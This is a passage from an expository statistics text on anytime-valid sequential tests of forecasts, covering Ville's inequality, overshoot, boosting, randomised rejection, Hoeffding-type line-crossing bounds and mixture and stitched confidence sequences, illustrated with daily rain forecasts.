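| Coin, suspected 0.9 | 50 tosses | 16.66 | not given |
| Coin, suspected 0.6 | 150 tosses | 13.15 | not given |
| Exchangeability (estimates) | 200 rounds | 11.20 | 18.69 |
| Exchangeability (estimates) | 2,000 rounds | 17.69 | 17.75 |

Committing to a short horizon allows a much lower threshold, but this advantage nearly vanishes by 2,000 rounds, when little wealth remains on uncrossed paths. Someone who commits to 200 rounds but then continues with the same threshold of 11.20 may have an error rate as high as 8.3%. For the coin with a suspected probability of 0.6, continuing past toss 150 with a threshold of 13.15 could raise the error rate to about 7.2%.

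How much power a lower threshold adds depends on what caused the gap. When the true probability of heads is 0.6, lowering the threshold raises the chance of detection within 150 tosses from 64.0% to 71.3%. When it is 0.9, the chance of detection within 50 tosses rises only from 99.96% to 99.97%. Overshoot leaves almost a third of the second test's error level unused, but the test already detected the bias almost every time.

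If the hypothesis includes many distributions, a lower threshold must be valid under all of them. This is easy for exchangeability, because the numbers u are uniform under every distribution in the hypothesis, so one simulation is enough.

Thresholds estimated by simulation have their own errors. For the coin with a suspected probability of 0.9, de la Peña and colleagues compared the exact threshold with an estimate from two million simulated paths. Counting the paths that crossed gave a threshold of 14.29, which is too low, though its true error rate of about 5.03% is only slightly above the 5% target. They also tried a correction based on the identity that average wealth at the crossing or the horizon is exactly 1. If the simulated average falls short of 1, they add the shortfall divided by b to the estimated crossing probability. This gave a valid threshold of 16.66, but the correction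 can also lower the threshold, and they leave open how often it helps.

Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, avoid the problem by using ranks. They simulate independent wealth paths under the hypothesis, record each path's highest wealth up to a fixed horizon, and use one of the largest of these maxima as the threshold. With 99 simulated paths and an error level of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-largest maximum. If the hypothesis is true, the real path's maximum is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it exceeds the threshold with probability at most 5%. This probability is an average over repetitions of both the simulation and the test, so it already accounts for simulation error. With fewer than 19 simulated paths, no finite threshold gives the 5% guarantee.

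The argument doesn't use the supermartingale property, so it doesn't cover what happens after the horizon. It also requires simulated paths that behave like the real one. Such paths are easy to generate for a test of exchangeability, but not for a weather forecaster whose future forecasts are unknown.

### Removing the overshoot

Another remedy is to change the bets. The doubling bettor with a target of 5 has 4 units after two heads and needs only one more. Staking 1 unit instead of 4 leaves 5 after heads and 3 after tails. With 3 units, the bettor stakes 2, which leaves 5 or 1, and from 1 the process starts again. Wealth always ends at exactly 0 or 5. Since the game is fair, the bettor reaches 5 with probability 1/5, which is Ville's bound.

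*Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) turns this idea into a general procedure called boosting. Each round, the procedure caps wealth at the threshold, which would normally lower its expected value. It then multiplies the round's growth factor by the largest number that keeps expected capped wealth at or below current wealth.

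With the coin whose suspected probability is 0.9, the bettor has 18.9 after five heads, and the next toss would normally leave 34.0 after heads or 3.8 after tails. A tester who stops at 20 has no use for the extra 14.0, so boosting in effect moves it to the tails outcome. Wealth is then 20 after heads and 17.8 after tails. The average is still 18.9, but one tail no longer removes most of the bettor's wealth.

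The boosted test never rejects later than the original. Fischer and Ramdas simulated tests of a normal mean at the 5% level, with 10,000 trials for each signal strength. Boosting reduced the number of observations by between 3.4% and 11.8% when the bettor knew the alternative, and by between 6.3% and 13.9% when the bettor estimated it during the test. The reductions under a known alternative were larger for stronger signals, where each bet is bigger and the original test overshoots more.

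For sequential forecasts, boosting has a practical advantage over a recalculated threshold because it needs only the distribution of the next growth factor given the past, which a rain forecast p_t supplies every morning. Methods that compute or simulate a threshold in advance need the distributions of all future rounds, which a forecaster may not have decided yet. Where these methods apply, they can be better. In Fischer and Ramdas's normal example, David Siegmund's approximations required even fewer observations than boosting, though they are exact only in the limit of very small error levels.

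The main drawback of boosting is that the tester has to fix the error level beforehand, because boosted wealth depends on the threshold. De la Peña and colleagues prefer to lower the threshold and keep wealth unchanged, so that others can still combine it with other evidence. But boosted wealth is also a test supermartingale and remains valid evidence at any stopping time.

### Randomising the final decision

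Boosting does not help a tester who has to stop with a wealth of 8. Under the usual rule that wealth counts for nothing, but Ramdas and Manole (2023), in *Randomized and exchangeable improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's inequalities*, found a way to use it. Let U be a random number, uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the data and the stopping rule. For any stopping time τ (no longer just the first crossing),

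P(M_τ ≥ U/α) ≤ α.

Given the wealth M_τ at stopping, the probability that U is at most αM_τ is the smaller of αM_τ and 1. This probability averages at most α, because expected wealth at a stopping time is at most 1.

The tester watches wealth as usual and rejects if it reaches 1/α. If the tester stops before then, a single draw of U determines whether to reject. At the 5% level, a final wealth of 8 leads to rejection with probability 40%.

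If the tester stops no later than N, this rule recovers the R_N term of the identity. If the tester stops only at the first crossing τ or at N, whichever comes first, the total error rate is P(τ ≤ N) + αR_N, which is the upper limit used above to certify thresholds. For the coin with a suspected probability of 0.6, the rule raises the error rate over 150 tosses from 2.9% to 4.7%. The remaining gap to 5% comes from overshoot, which randomisation does not recover.

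The tester may use U only once, after stopping. Suppose someone draws U at the start and then rejects as soon as wealth reaches 20U. If the wealth process attains Ville's bound at every level, as the fair Brownian bet does, the error rate is

0.05 + 0.05 × log 20 ≈ 20%.

Drawing a new U every day is even worse. If a bettor never bets, their wealth stays at 1, so the tester rejects with probability 5% each day and is certain to reject eventually. Ville's inequality therefore has no randomised version in its "for some t" form, though it does have one for a single stopping time.

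The randomised rule is never less powerful than the usual one, but its results are harder to reproduce, as Ramdas and Manole acknowledge. Two testers who stop on the same day with a wealth of 8 may reach opposite conclusions about the same forecaster.

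## Straight-line bounds on the running forecast error

The running error S_t has no fixed lower bound, so Ville's inequality doesn't apply to it directly. Koolen and colleagues' version, which allows a growing credit limit, doesn't help either. For a coin forecast at 0.5, S_t can be anywhere from −t/2 to t/2 on day t. Any target S_t can reach therefore grows no faster than the credit limit, and their bound on the probability of reaching it is 1.

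The usual solution is to work with e^{λS_t}, where λ is a positive constant, because it is always positive and is large exactly when S_t is large. But it isn't a supermartingale even if the forecasts are right, because the exponential curve bends upwards. With λ = 0.245, one toss of a fair coin multiplies e^{λS_t} by 1.130 after heads and by 0.885 after tails, and these average 1.0075. Its expected value therefore grows by 0.75% with each daily toss, and after 400 days it is almost 20 times its starting value. The process is a submartingale, so Ville's inequality doesn't apply to it.

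To fix this, we subtract something in the exponent that cancels the growth. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales*, speak of terms that "pull down" the submartingale. For outcomes that are 0 or 1, it is enough to subtract λ²/8 a day, which gives

M_t = exp(λS_t − λ²t/8).

### Hoeffding's lemma

The constant 1/8 comes from a lemma that Wassily Hoeffding used in 1963. Suppose that, given the past, an error X has mean zero and always lies between −g and h. Then for every λ,

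E[e^{λX} | past] ≤ exp(λ²(g + h)²/8).

The error of a rain forecast p lies between −p and 1 − p, so g + h = 1 and the right-hand side is e^{λ²/8}. The proof in this case takes only a little calculus.

1. Let L(λ) be the logarithm of the left-hand side. The error is 1 − p with probability p and −p otherwise, so L(λ) = log(1 − p + pe^λ) − λp.
2. At λ = 0 this is zero. Its derivative is u − p, where u = pe^λ/(1 − p + pe^λ). At λ = 0 we have u = p, so the derivative is zero there too.
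3. The second derivative is u(1 − u). Since u lies between 0 and 1, this is at most 1/4.
4. A function that starts at zero with zero slope, and whose second derivative never exceeds 1/4, is at most λ²/8. This is Taylor's theorem.

Vovk (2018), in *Hoeffding's inequality in game-theoretic probability*, gives the same argument for outcomes anywhere in an interval, such as the fraction of a day on which it rains. The extra step is to reduce this case to two points. Between the ends of the interval, the curve e^{λx} lies below the straight line joining its endpoints, so moving all the probability to the ends while keeping the mean at zero can only increase the expectation of e^{λx}. The two-point case is therefore the worst, and the calculus above covers it.

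The forecasts may depend on the past, so we need the lemma in its conditional form, which *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also proves and uses for a different purpose. The lemma is convenient here because its bound does not depend on p. The forecaster can say 0.2 today and 0.7 tomorrow, for any reason, and λ²/8 is enough on both days.

M_t is a test supermartingale because it starts at 1, is never negative, and is multiplied each day by exp(λ(y_t − p_t) − λ²/8), whose conditional expectation is at most 1 if p_t is the true conditional probability. M_t is still a supermartingale if the forecaster sometimes overstates the chance of rain, since overstating it lowers the factor's conditional expectation.

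We can also read M_t as money. Vovk's proof contains an explicit bet that does at least as well. In the notation for bets used earlier, the stake on day t is

λ_t = (e^{λ(1−p_t)} − e^{−λp_t}) × e^{−λ²/8}.

With λ = 0.245 and a forecast of 0.5, the fraction of wealth staked per unit of error is about 0.244, very close to λ. To end up with exactly M_t, someone placing this bet has to throw away some money each day, and for 0/1 outcomes the amount is the same whether or not it rains. It is 0.002% of wealth at a forecast of 0.5 and 0.25% at a forecast of 0.2. Over 400 days, a daily loss of 0.25% reduces expected wealth from 1 to 0.37.

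### The line

By Ville's inequality, the probability that M_t ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Taking logarithms of M_t ≥ 1/α and dividing by λ gives the equivalent condition

S_t ≥ log(1/α)/λ + λt/8.

If the forecasts are right, then with probability at least 1 − α the running error stays forever below the line that starts at log(1/α)/λ and rises by λ/8 a day.

The tester has to choose λ before seeing the outcomes. A large λ gives a line that starts low and rises steeply, while a small λ gives one that starts high and rises slowly. To make the line as low as possible on a particular day m, we set

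λ = √(8 log(1/α)/m),

which makes the two terms equal on that day. For α = 0.05 and m = 400, log 20 is 2.996 and λ is about 0.245. The line starts at 12.24 and rises by 0.0306 a day, so it is at 15.3 on day 100, 24.5 on day 400 and 61.2 on day 1,600. (The value for day 400 is also what Hoeffding's fixed-time inequality gives for that day alone.)

Other choices of m give other lines:

| Line tuned to | Start | Day 100 | Day 400 | Day 1,600 |
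| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 100 | 6.1 | 12.2 | 30.6 | 104.0 |
| Day 400 | 12.2 | 15.3 | 24.5 | 61.2 |
| Day 1,600 | 24.5 | 26.0 | 30.6 | 49.0 |

If the tester misjudges the horizon by a factor of four in either direction, the line is 25% higher at the actual horizon than it could have been, which seems tolerable. If the tester is wrong by a factor of 16, the line is more than twice as high as it could have been. The tester can't draw all three lines and use whichever is lowest, because each has its own 5% chance of a false alarm and together they could have up to a 15% chance.

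The line's slope matters most when the forecaster is biased. If it rains an average of 10 percentage points more often than the forecasts imply, S_t rises by about 0.1 a day and meets the line tuned to day 400 after roughly 176 days. With a bias of 5 points, this takes about 630 days. With a steady bias of 3 points, S_t rises more slowly than the line, so the test may well never detect the bias. To detect small biases, a tester must either use a flatter line, which takes longer to detect large ones, or use a curved boundary whose slope falls towards zero.

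The bound so far detects only forecasts that are too low. Applying the same argument to −S_t covers forecasts that are too high. To test for both with a total error level of 5%, we give each side 2.5%. The lines tuned to day 400 then start at ±13.6 and reach ±27.2 on that day.

### The general condition

The argument used the numbers λ²/8 and t only to cancel the growth of e^{λS_t}. Howard and colleagues replace them with a function ψ(λ) and an accumulated variance V_t, and ask for just one thing. For every λ from 0 up to some limit λ_max, there must be a nonnegative supermartingale L_t(λ), starting at 1 or less, such that

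exp(λS_t − ψ(λ)V_t) ≤ L_t(λ) at all times.

They then call S_t "sub-ψ" with variance process V_t.

V_t starts at zero, never decreases, and measures how much S_t could have varied by time t. It could be a count of rounds, a sum of conditional variances, or a sum of squared errors, which is known only after the outcomes are observed. For each unit of V_t, we subtract ψ(λ) in the exponent to offset the expected growth that comes from exponentiating S_t. When the errors are independent draws from a single distribution with mean zero, we can take V_t = t and let ψ(λ) be the cumulant-generating function, the logarithm of E[e^{λX}], where X is a single error. The exponential process is then exactly a martingale.

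The exponential process only has to lie below a supermartingale. Ville's inequality still gives a bound, because if the smaller process reaches a level then the larger one has reached it too. This weaker condition is usually unnecessary for a single running error. Howard and colleagues include it to cover random matrices, where S_t is a largest eigenvalue and the exponential process isn't itself a supermartingale. The dominating supermartingale then starts at the dimension of the matrix, and the probability bound grows by that factor.

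Four choices of ψ cover most uses. In each case the errors must have mean zero given the past.

| Case | ψ(λ) | Assumption on each error X | V_t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian | λ²/2 | between −g_t and h_t, limits known before the round | sum of ((g_i + h_i)/2)² |
| Bernoulli | (1/gh) log[(ge^{hλ} + he^{−gλ})/(g + h)] | between −g and h, the same limits every round | ght |
| Poisson | (e^{cλ} − cλ − 1)/c² | at most c | sum of conditional variances |
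| Gamma | λ²/(2(1 − cλ)), for λ < 1/c | E[X^k given the past] ≤ (k!/2)c^{k−2} × conditional variance, for k = 3, 4, … | sum of conditional variances |

The rain forecasts fall under the Gaussian case. Their errors have a range of 1, so V_t = t/4, and ψ(λ)V_t = λ²t/8 as before. "Gaussian" here means only that e^{λS_t} is on average no larger than it would be if S_t were normal with mean 0 and variance V_t. The errors themselves needn't be normally distributed.

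The Bernoulli case is the most precise if the forecast is the same every day. For a constant forecast p, g = p and h = 1 − p, V_t is the true variance p(1 − p)t, and the exponential process is a martingale. The Bernoulli case is a poor choice when the forecast changes from day to day. In the town from the first section, where the forecast is 0.2 after dry days and 0.7 after wet ones, the errors range from −0.7 to 0.8. A single pair of limits has to cover both kinds of day, so V_t grows by 0.56 a day, more than twice as fast as in the Gaussian case.

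The Poisson case allows forecasts to change and still takes advantage of low variance. It requires only an upper limit on the errors, here c = 1. Each day it adds p_t(1 − p_t) to the accumulated variance, which is 0.16 or 0.21 in that town instead of 0.25, but its ψ is larger.

The gamma case is for errors with no upper limit, such as those in forecasts of rainfall amounts. The assumption in the table, due to Sergei Bernstein, ensures that very large errors are sufficiently rare. The name is slightly misleading, since this ψ isn't the cumulant-generating function of a gamma distribution. Howard and colleagues use this ψ mainly because it is easy to compute with. The gamma case is also nearly universal. If the errors are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero, and E[e^{λX}] is finite for some positive λ, then it applies with a suitable c and a suitable multiple of t as the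 clock.

All four functions are close to λ²/2 when λ is small and differ only from the λ³ term onwards, so V_t can reasonably be called a variance in every case. The choice of ψ therefore matters less over long horizons, where a small λ is used. At λ = 0.245, ψ is 0.0300 in the Gaussian case, 0.0326 in the Poisson case with c = 1, and 0.0397 in the gamma case with c = 1. Using a small λ does not remove the difference between the clocks.

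### The line-crossing theorem

Part (a) of Howard and colleagues' main theorem turns the general condition into a line. For any positive a and b,

P(S_t ≥ a + bV_t for some t) ≤ exp(−a D(b)),

where D(b) is the largest λ for which ψ(λ)/λ ≤ b (strictly, the supremum of such λ). Ramdas (2018), in *The mother theorem*, lecture notes on the same result, calls D the "decay" transform, because it sets how fast the probability falls as the line moves up.

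The proof is short.

1. Choose any positive λ with ψ(λ) ≤ bλ. If S_t ≥ a + bV_t, then λS_t − bλV_t ≥ aλ.
2. V_t is never negative, so replacing bλ by the smaller number ψ(λ) can only increase the left-hand side. Hence exp(λS_t − ψ(λ)V_t) ≥ e^{aλ}.
3. The supermartingale L_t(λ) lies above this process, so it has reached e^{aλ} as well. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever does so is at most e^{−aλ}.
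4. This holds for every λ that step 1 allows, and the largest gives the smallest bound.

If no positive λ qualifies, D(b) is zero and the theorem gives only the trivial probability bound of 1. This doesn't happen in any of the four cases above. Ramdas (2018), in *Proof of the mother theorem*, shows that for functions like these ψ(λ)/λ increases continuously from zero, so D(b) is the λ at which this ratio equals b, as long as b is below the largest value the ratio approaches.

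In the Gaussian case ψ(λ)/λ = λ/2, so D(b) = 2b and the bound is e^{−2ab}. David Blackwell proved this bound in 1997 for martingales whose steps are at most 1 in size, with t as the clock. In the gamma case D(b) = 2b/(1 + 2cb). The Poisson and Bernoulli cases have no simple formula for D(b), but a computer can find it quickly.

The theorem has three further parts, which are equivalent to the first for functions like those in the table. One of them gives a rule for tuning the line, which is to choose the line through a given point that has the lowest probability bound. In the Gaussian case, that line has half the slope of the line from the origin to the point, so it starts at half the point's height. In the worked example, for instance, the line that reaches 24.5 on day 400 starts at 12.2.

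We can use the theorem to see how cautious that line is for a particular forecaster. Suppose the forecaster says 0.2 every day and the true probability is always 0.2. With the Bernoulli ψ, D(b) is 0.357, and the bound on the chance of ever crossing is exp(−12.24 × 0.357), or about 1.3%. The Poisson ψ, which doesn't require the forecast to be constant, gives 1.6%. Both bounds are well below the 5% the tester meant to allow, because the line allows for a daily variance of 0.25 when the actual variance is 0.16.

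### When the line is exact

For standard Brownian motion B_t the Gaussian bound isn't a bound at all but the exact answer:

P(B_t ≥ a + bt for some t > 0) = e^{−2ab}.

To see why, take λ = 2b. The exponential process is then exp(2b(B_t − bt)), which is a martingale, so its expected value does not fall. Its paths are continuous, so it equals exactly e^{2ab} when B_t meets the line, with no overshoot. Because B_t/t tends to zero, the exponential process also tends to zero on every path that never crosses the line. This removes all three sources of slack in the exact identity of de la Peña and colleagues, who also point out that only upward jumps loosen the bound, so a process that jumps downwards can attain it too.

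*Information on trajectories* (2026) states this in terms of the martingale's maximum. If the martingale tends to zero and has no overshoot, its maximum has the same distribution as 1/U, where U is uniform between 0 and 1. Taking logarithms shows that the greatest height of Brownian motion above the sloping line bt has an exponential distribution with mean 1/(2b).

Forecast errors come in jumps, so a real record overshoots the line a little. Howard and colleagues give a two-sided estimate of what this costs. Suppose that

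- exp(D(b)S_t − ψ(D(b))V_t) is a martingale starting at 1,
- S_t − bV_t tends to −∞, and
- S_t is never more than ε above the line when it first crosses.

Then the true crossing probability lies between e^{−(a+ε)D(b)} and e^{−aD(b)}. The theorem gives the upper limit. The lower limit holds because the martingale is at most e^{(a+ε)D(b)} at the crossing and ends at zero on paths that never cross. Its expected value must be 1, so the probability of crossing is at least e^{−(a+ε)D(b)}.

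For a fair coin forecast at 0.5 and the line tuned to 400 tosses, ε is 0.47, because S_t is below the line one toss before it crosses, and on the next toss it can rise by at most 0.5 while the line rises by 0.03. We need the Bernoulli ψ, which gives D(b) = 0.2454, because with the Gaussian ψ the process is only a supermartingale. The probability of ever crossing is then between 4.4% and 5.0%. With a line tuned to 40,000 tosses, it is between 4.9% and 5.0%. The steps are as large as before, but λ is a tenth of the size, so an overshoot of half a unit hardly changes the exponential.

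The errors here are independent and identically distributed, with mean zero and finite variance, and time is measured by the true variance of their sum. If the line's intercept grows in proportion to √m and its slope shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, the probability that the sum crosses the line tends to the Brownian value, e^{−2ab}, as m grows. So no bound that relies on the Gaussian condition alone can be smaller than e^{−2ab}.

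A longer horizon doesn't help in the same way when the forecaster correctly says 0.2 every day. The two-sided estimate puts the probability of crossing the line tuned to 400 days between 1.0% and 1.3%, and as the horizon grows, this probability tends to about 0.9% rather than 5%. Overshoot becomes negligible, but the bound still assumes a variance of 0.25 a day when the actual variance is 0.16.

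## Curved bounds and confidence sequences

A straight line bounds the running error, but the margin of error it gives for the forecaster's average bias never shrinks to zero. The estimate of that bias is S_t/t, so its margin of error is the height of the line divided by t. The two-sided line tuned to day 400 has height 13.6 + 0.034t, which gives a margin of 13.6/t + 0.034. This margin falls toward 0.034 as the record grows. After a century of daily forecasts it would still be 3.4 percentage points, too wide to distinguish an unbiased forecaster from one who is 3 points off.

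The margin shrinks to zero only if the boundary grows more slowly than t. But no valid boundary can grow more slowly than √(2V_t log log V_t), because the law of the iterated logarithm implies that S_t keeps returning to the neighbourhood of that curve. Howard and colleagues construct boundaries between these two limits by mixing many values of λ and by stitching many lines together.

### Mixing over λ

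The line is straight because it comes from a single λ. For every λ, positive or negative, the process

M_t(λ) = exp(λS_t − λ²V_t/2), with V_t = t/4,

is a test supermartingale if the forecasts are right. As in the discussion of discounted least squares, a bettor can divide the opening unit among many accounts, one for each λ, according to a density w(λ) that never changes. Total wealth M_t = ∫ M_t(λ) w(λ) dλ is then a test supermartingale too, because

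E[M_t | F_{t−1}] = ∫ E[M_t(λ) | F_{t−1}] w(λ) dλ ≤ ∫ M_{t−1}(λ) w(λ) dλ = M_{t−1}.

We may swap the expectation and the integral because nothing in them is negative.

We can calculate the total exactly for a normal density with mean 0 and variance 1/ρ. The derivation has four steps, and we drop the subscripts of S and V.

1. The density is √(ρ/2π) exp(−ρλ²/2). Multiplying it by M_t(λ) gives the exponent λS − λ²(V + ρ)/2.
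2. Completing the square turns this into S²/(2(V + ρ)) − ((V + ρ)/2)(λ − S/(V + ρ))².
3. Only the squared bracket involves λ, and the exponential of that part integrates to √(2π/(V + ρ)). Total wealth is therefore M_t = √(ρ/(V + ρ)) × exp(S²/(2(V + ρ))).
4. By Ville's inequality, M_t ever reaches 1/α with probability at most α. Taking logarithms and solving for S turns M_t ≥ 1/α into |S| ≥ u(V), where

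u(V) = √((V + ρ) log((V + ρ)/(α²ρ))).

If the forecasts are right, then with probability at least 1 − α the running error stays between −u(V_t) and u(V_t) at all times. With linear bounds, we had to give each side half of α. The curved bound needs no split because it uses a single total of all the accounts, both those that bet on rain and those that bet on dry days.

With hindsight, the best λ is S/V, and an account that used it from the start would now hold exp(S²/(2V)). The second factor in step 3 is close to this amount. The first factor is roughly the fraction of it that is left when λ is not known in advance. For the value of ρ used below, that fraction is about 0.33 on day 400.

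Ville's 1939 work, which introduced the inequality, already contained a mixture for coin tossing. The normal mixture goes back to Robbins (1970), in *Statistical Methods Related to the Law of the Iterated Logarithm*. Robbins began developing the method with David Siegmund in 1968, according to Lai (2009), in *Martingales in Sequential Analysis and Time Series, 1945–1985*.

### Tuning ρ

The normal mixture boundary grows like √(V log V), so divided by t it does shrink to zero. The tester still has to choose ρ before seeing any outcomes, and this choice determines when the boundary is tightest. To make it as low as possible at V = m, set the derivative of u(m)² with respect to ρ to zero. The result is

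log((m + ρ)/(α²ρ)) = m/ρ.

Writing x for m/ρ, this becomes x = 2 log(1/α) + log(1 + x). For α = 0.05 the first term is 5.99. Starting from x = 8 and feeding each answer back into the right-hand side gives 8.19 and then 8.21, where it settles. (The exact solution uses the Lambert W function, which most mathematical software includes.)

For 0/1 outcomes and a target of 400 days, m = 100, so ρ = 100/8.21, or about 12.2. The condition on ρ also simplifies the boundary's height at m to √(m(1 + m/ρ)). On day 400 that is 10 × √9.21, or 30.4. The two-sided line tuned to the same day is at 27.2, so the curve is about 12% higher that day. The line is lower than the curve only from about day 130 to day 1,140.

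A curve also suffers much less than a line if the tester misjudges the horizon:

| Mixture tuned to | ρ | Day 100 | Day 400 | Day 1,600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 100 | 3.0 | 15.2 | 31.3 | 66.2 |
| Day 400 | 12.2 | 16.3 | 30.4 | 62.6 |
| Day 1,600 | 48.7 | 21.7 | 32.5 | 60.7 |

A tuning error of a factor of four raises the boundary by 3% to 7%, whereas it raised the line by 25%. The direction of the error matters when the factor is 16, because tuning to day 100 raises the boundary by 9% on day 1,600, while tuning to day 1,600 raises it by 43% on day 100. Even at 100 times the planned V, the boundary is only 3.6√V, up from 3.0√V. Howard and colleagues therefore advise choosing a low m when in doubt. They also point out that much earlier work on mixtures ignored tuning.

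Anyone who takes a formula from another paper should check how it defines ρ. *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference* (Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues, 2021) gives the same boundary, but its ρ corresponds to 1/√ρ here, so a large value in one formula is a small value in the other.

A tester who only worries about forecasts that are too low can put all the money on positive λ. The boundary then has no exact formula, but a close upper bound for it is

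√(2(V + ρ) log(1 + √((V + ρ)/ρ)/(2α))).

The one-sided curved boundary is almost the same as the two-sided boundary at error level 2α, so we can tune it by doubling α in the equation for ρ. At the 5% level, this gives ρ ≈ 15.1 and a height of 27.8 on day 400, compared with 24.5 for the one-sided line.

### Stitching lines together

Darling and Robbins used a different method in 1967, a year before the first of the Robbins–Siegmund mixtures. They divided time into blocks and used a separate linear bound in each. Howard and colleagues refined the construction and called it stitching. In the Gaussian case, with blocks that double in length, stitching works as follows.

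1. Let block k run from V = 2^k to V = 2^(k+1), for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. For daily rain forecasts the blocks are days 4 to 8, 8 to 16, 16 to 32, and so on.
2. Give block k a share w_k of the error level, with shares that add up to 1. Howard and colleagues use w_k = 1/(3.106 × (k + 1)^1.4), where 3.106 is the sum of 1/n^1.4 over all positive whole numbers n. The first block gets 32% of α and the second gets 12%. The seventh, which contains V = 100, gets 2.1%.
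3. Give each block a line with error level w_k α. Let r_k = log(1/(w_k α)), so that the line is r_k/λ + λV/2, and choose λ to suit the geometric middle of the block. There the line is at √(2r_k V), or 1.414√(r_k V). At both ends it is at 1.436√(r_k V), a multiple of √V only 1.5% larger.
4. Add the shares. The probability that S_t ever crosses any of the lines is at most the sum of w_k α, which is α.
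5. Replace the chain of lines with a smooth curve above it. Within block k, k + 1 is at most log(2V)/log 2, so r_k is at most 1.4 log log(2V) + log(5.19/α). The constant 5.19 is 3.106/(log 2)^1.4.

Taking the factor 1.4 out of the square root and rounding the constants up gives

P(S_t ≥ 1.7 √(V_t (log log(2V_t) + 0.72 log(5.2/α))) for some t with V_t ≥ 1) ≤ α.

For a two-sided bound, replace 5.2 by 10.4.

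The double logarithm comes from how the error level is shared among the blocks. A record with accumulated variance V is roughly in block number log₂ V, and that block's share is proportional to (log V)^−1.4. The height of the block's line depends on the logarithm of its share, which contains a multiple of log log V.

The shares also limit late crossings. Blocks from V = 64 onwards together have 38% of α, so at the 5% level the probability of any crossing after that point is at most 1.9%. The remaining shares tend to zero as the record grows, so with probability 1 S_t crosses the curve only finitely often. With blocks that grow by a factor close to 1 and an exponent close to 1 in place of 1.4, the leading constant falls from 1.7 towards √2. Stitching thus proves the upper half of the law of the iterated logarithm, and it also gives explicit bounds at finite times, which the law does not. A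 smaller leading constant requires a larger additive one, because shorter blocks are more numerous and a slower decline in the shares leaves less of α for the early blocks.

The bounds have not changed very much in half a century. With the leading constant set to 1.7 and an error level of 2.5%, the additive term is 4.52 in Darling and Robbins's 1967 bound and 3.78 in the best stitched bound of Howard and colleagues. This comparison uses a rescaling of the older bound that Howard and colleagues justify only heuristically in general. At V = 100, the two bounds differ in height by about 6%.

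Howard and colleagues can also work in reverse, starting from a concave curve that the tester wants to use. In each block they draw the straight line joining the curve's two endpoints. The line lies below the curve, so S_t cannot cross the curve in that block without crossing the line. The line-crossing theorem bounds the probability of crossing each line, and the sum of these bounds is a bound for the curve. For example, S_t has at most a 2.5% probability of crossing the curve 1.7√(V(log log(eV) + 3.46)) while V is between 1 and 10^20, an upper limit that daily forecasts will not reach in practice. At V = 100 the curve's height is 38.7, compared with 39.9 for the explicit formula at the same error level.

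### Why slower growth often means a wider bound

Since log log V grows more slowly than log V, the stitched bound eventually falls below the normal mixture bound, but for rain forecasts this takes a very long time. The boundaries in the next table are all two-sided with α = 0.05. In the last column, the blocks are shifted so that the first one, which has the largest share of α, begins at V = 100.

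| Day | V | Line | Normal mixture | Stitched from V = 1 | Stitched from V = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 25 | 17.0 | 16.3 | 19.4 | 31.7 |
| 400 | 100 | 27.2 | 30.4 | 39.9 | 31.7 |
| 1,600 | 400 | 67.9 | 62.6 | 81.5 | 72.7 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 353.1 | 168.6 | 208.0 | 194.0 |
| 40,000 | 10,000 | 1,371.7 | 356.6 | 421.1 | 399.1 |

The stitched bound that starts at V = 1 is lower than the mixture for about the first six weeks, then higher until roughly day 26 million. The one that starts at V = 100 is higher than the mixture from the beginning until about day 7 million, which is nearly 20,000 years.

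The difference between the stitched and mixture bounds comes partly from the method and partly from how the opening money is divided. Suppose a bettor has one account per block and starts account k with a share w_k of the opening unit. A mixture test rejects when the accounts' total reaches 1/α, while stitching rejects only when a single account reaches 1/α by itself. *A general recipe for data-adaptive anytime-valid envelopes for iterative algorithms* (2026) describes stitching, in a more general setting, as keeping only the largest term of a weighted sum. This gives a closed formula. The mixture bound from the same accounts is never higher than the lowest of their lines, and it is easy to compute numerically. Howard and colleagues do not recommend using their stitched bound in practice unless a simple formula is vital.

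How the bettor divides the money among values of λ matters even when the accounts are pooled. The most useful λ at accumulated variance V is about S/V, which is a few multiples of 1/√V near the boundary. On day 400 it is about 0.3. The normal density with ρ = 12.2 has a standard deviation of 0.29, so much of the money is near that value. Later the most useful λ moves towards zero, where the normal density is nearly flat, and the amount of money near it shrinks like 1/√V. The money in those accounts must then grow by a factor of order √V before the test can reject, which is why the boundary contains log V.

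Every density that is continuous and positive at λ = 0 has the same problem. Howard and colleagues show that for large V the boundary depends on such a density only through its value at zero. To obtain log log growth, the density must be infinite at zero, like 1/(λ (log 1/λ)^1.4). The share of the money placed between λ/2 and λ then falls only slowly as λ shrinks. This leaves enough money for very large V, but money reserved for V = 10^12 doesn't help on day 400.

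Comparing growth rates can therefore mislead. Chugg and Ramdas (2025) tabulate the limiting widths of several methods in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*. For independent observations with standard deviation σ, the margin for the mean is close to σ√(log t/t) with Robbins's mixture and σ√(2 log log t/t) with the best stitched bounds. These expressions favour stitching at every sample size, because 2 log log t is always smaller than log t, but they omit the terms involving α and the widening caused by the many blocks, which dominate at realistic sizes. Chugg and Ramdas derived a mixture-type bound and a stitched one from the same inequality, and they too report that stitching helps only at sample sizes that may exceed those of typical experiments.

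### No boundary is best at all times

No boundary is as low as the line on day 400 and also as low as the stitched bound in the distant future. This is because the normal mixture boundary cannot be lowered further, at least for Brownian motion, which already crosses it with probability exactly α for the same reasons as with a straight line. Robbins and Siegmund published this result for mixtures in general in 1970.

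Howard and colleagues extend this to sums that move in jumps. For a fair coin forecast at 0.5, the crossing probability rises towards α as we tune the boundary to later days, as it did for the line. They conclude that, in the Gaussian case, nobody can lower an exact mixture boundary over any stretch of time without raising it elsewhere or losing the guarantee for some process that meets the Gaussian condition.

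This holds for every choice of the density w(λ), so there are infinitely many unimprovable boundaries. Any two of them must intersect, because if one lay below the other throughout, Brownian motion would cross the lower one with a higher probability, yet both probabilities equal α. A tester who chooses a tighter bound at some times must therefore accept a looser one at others.

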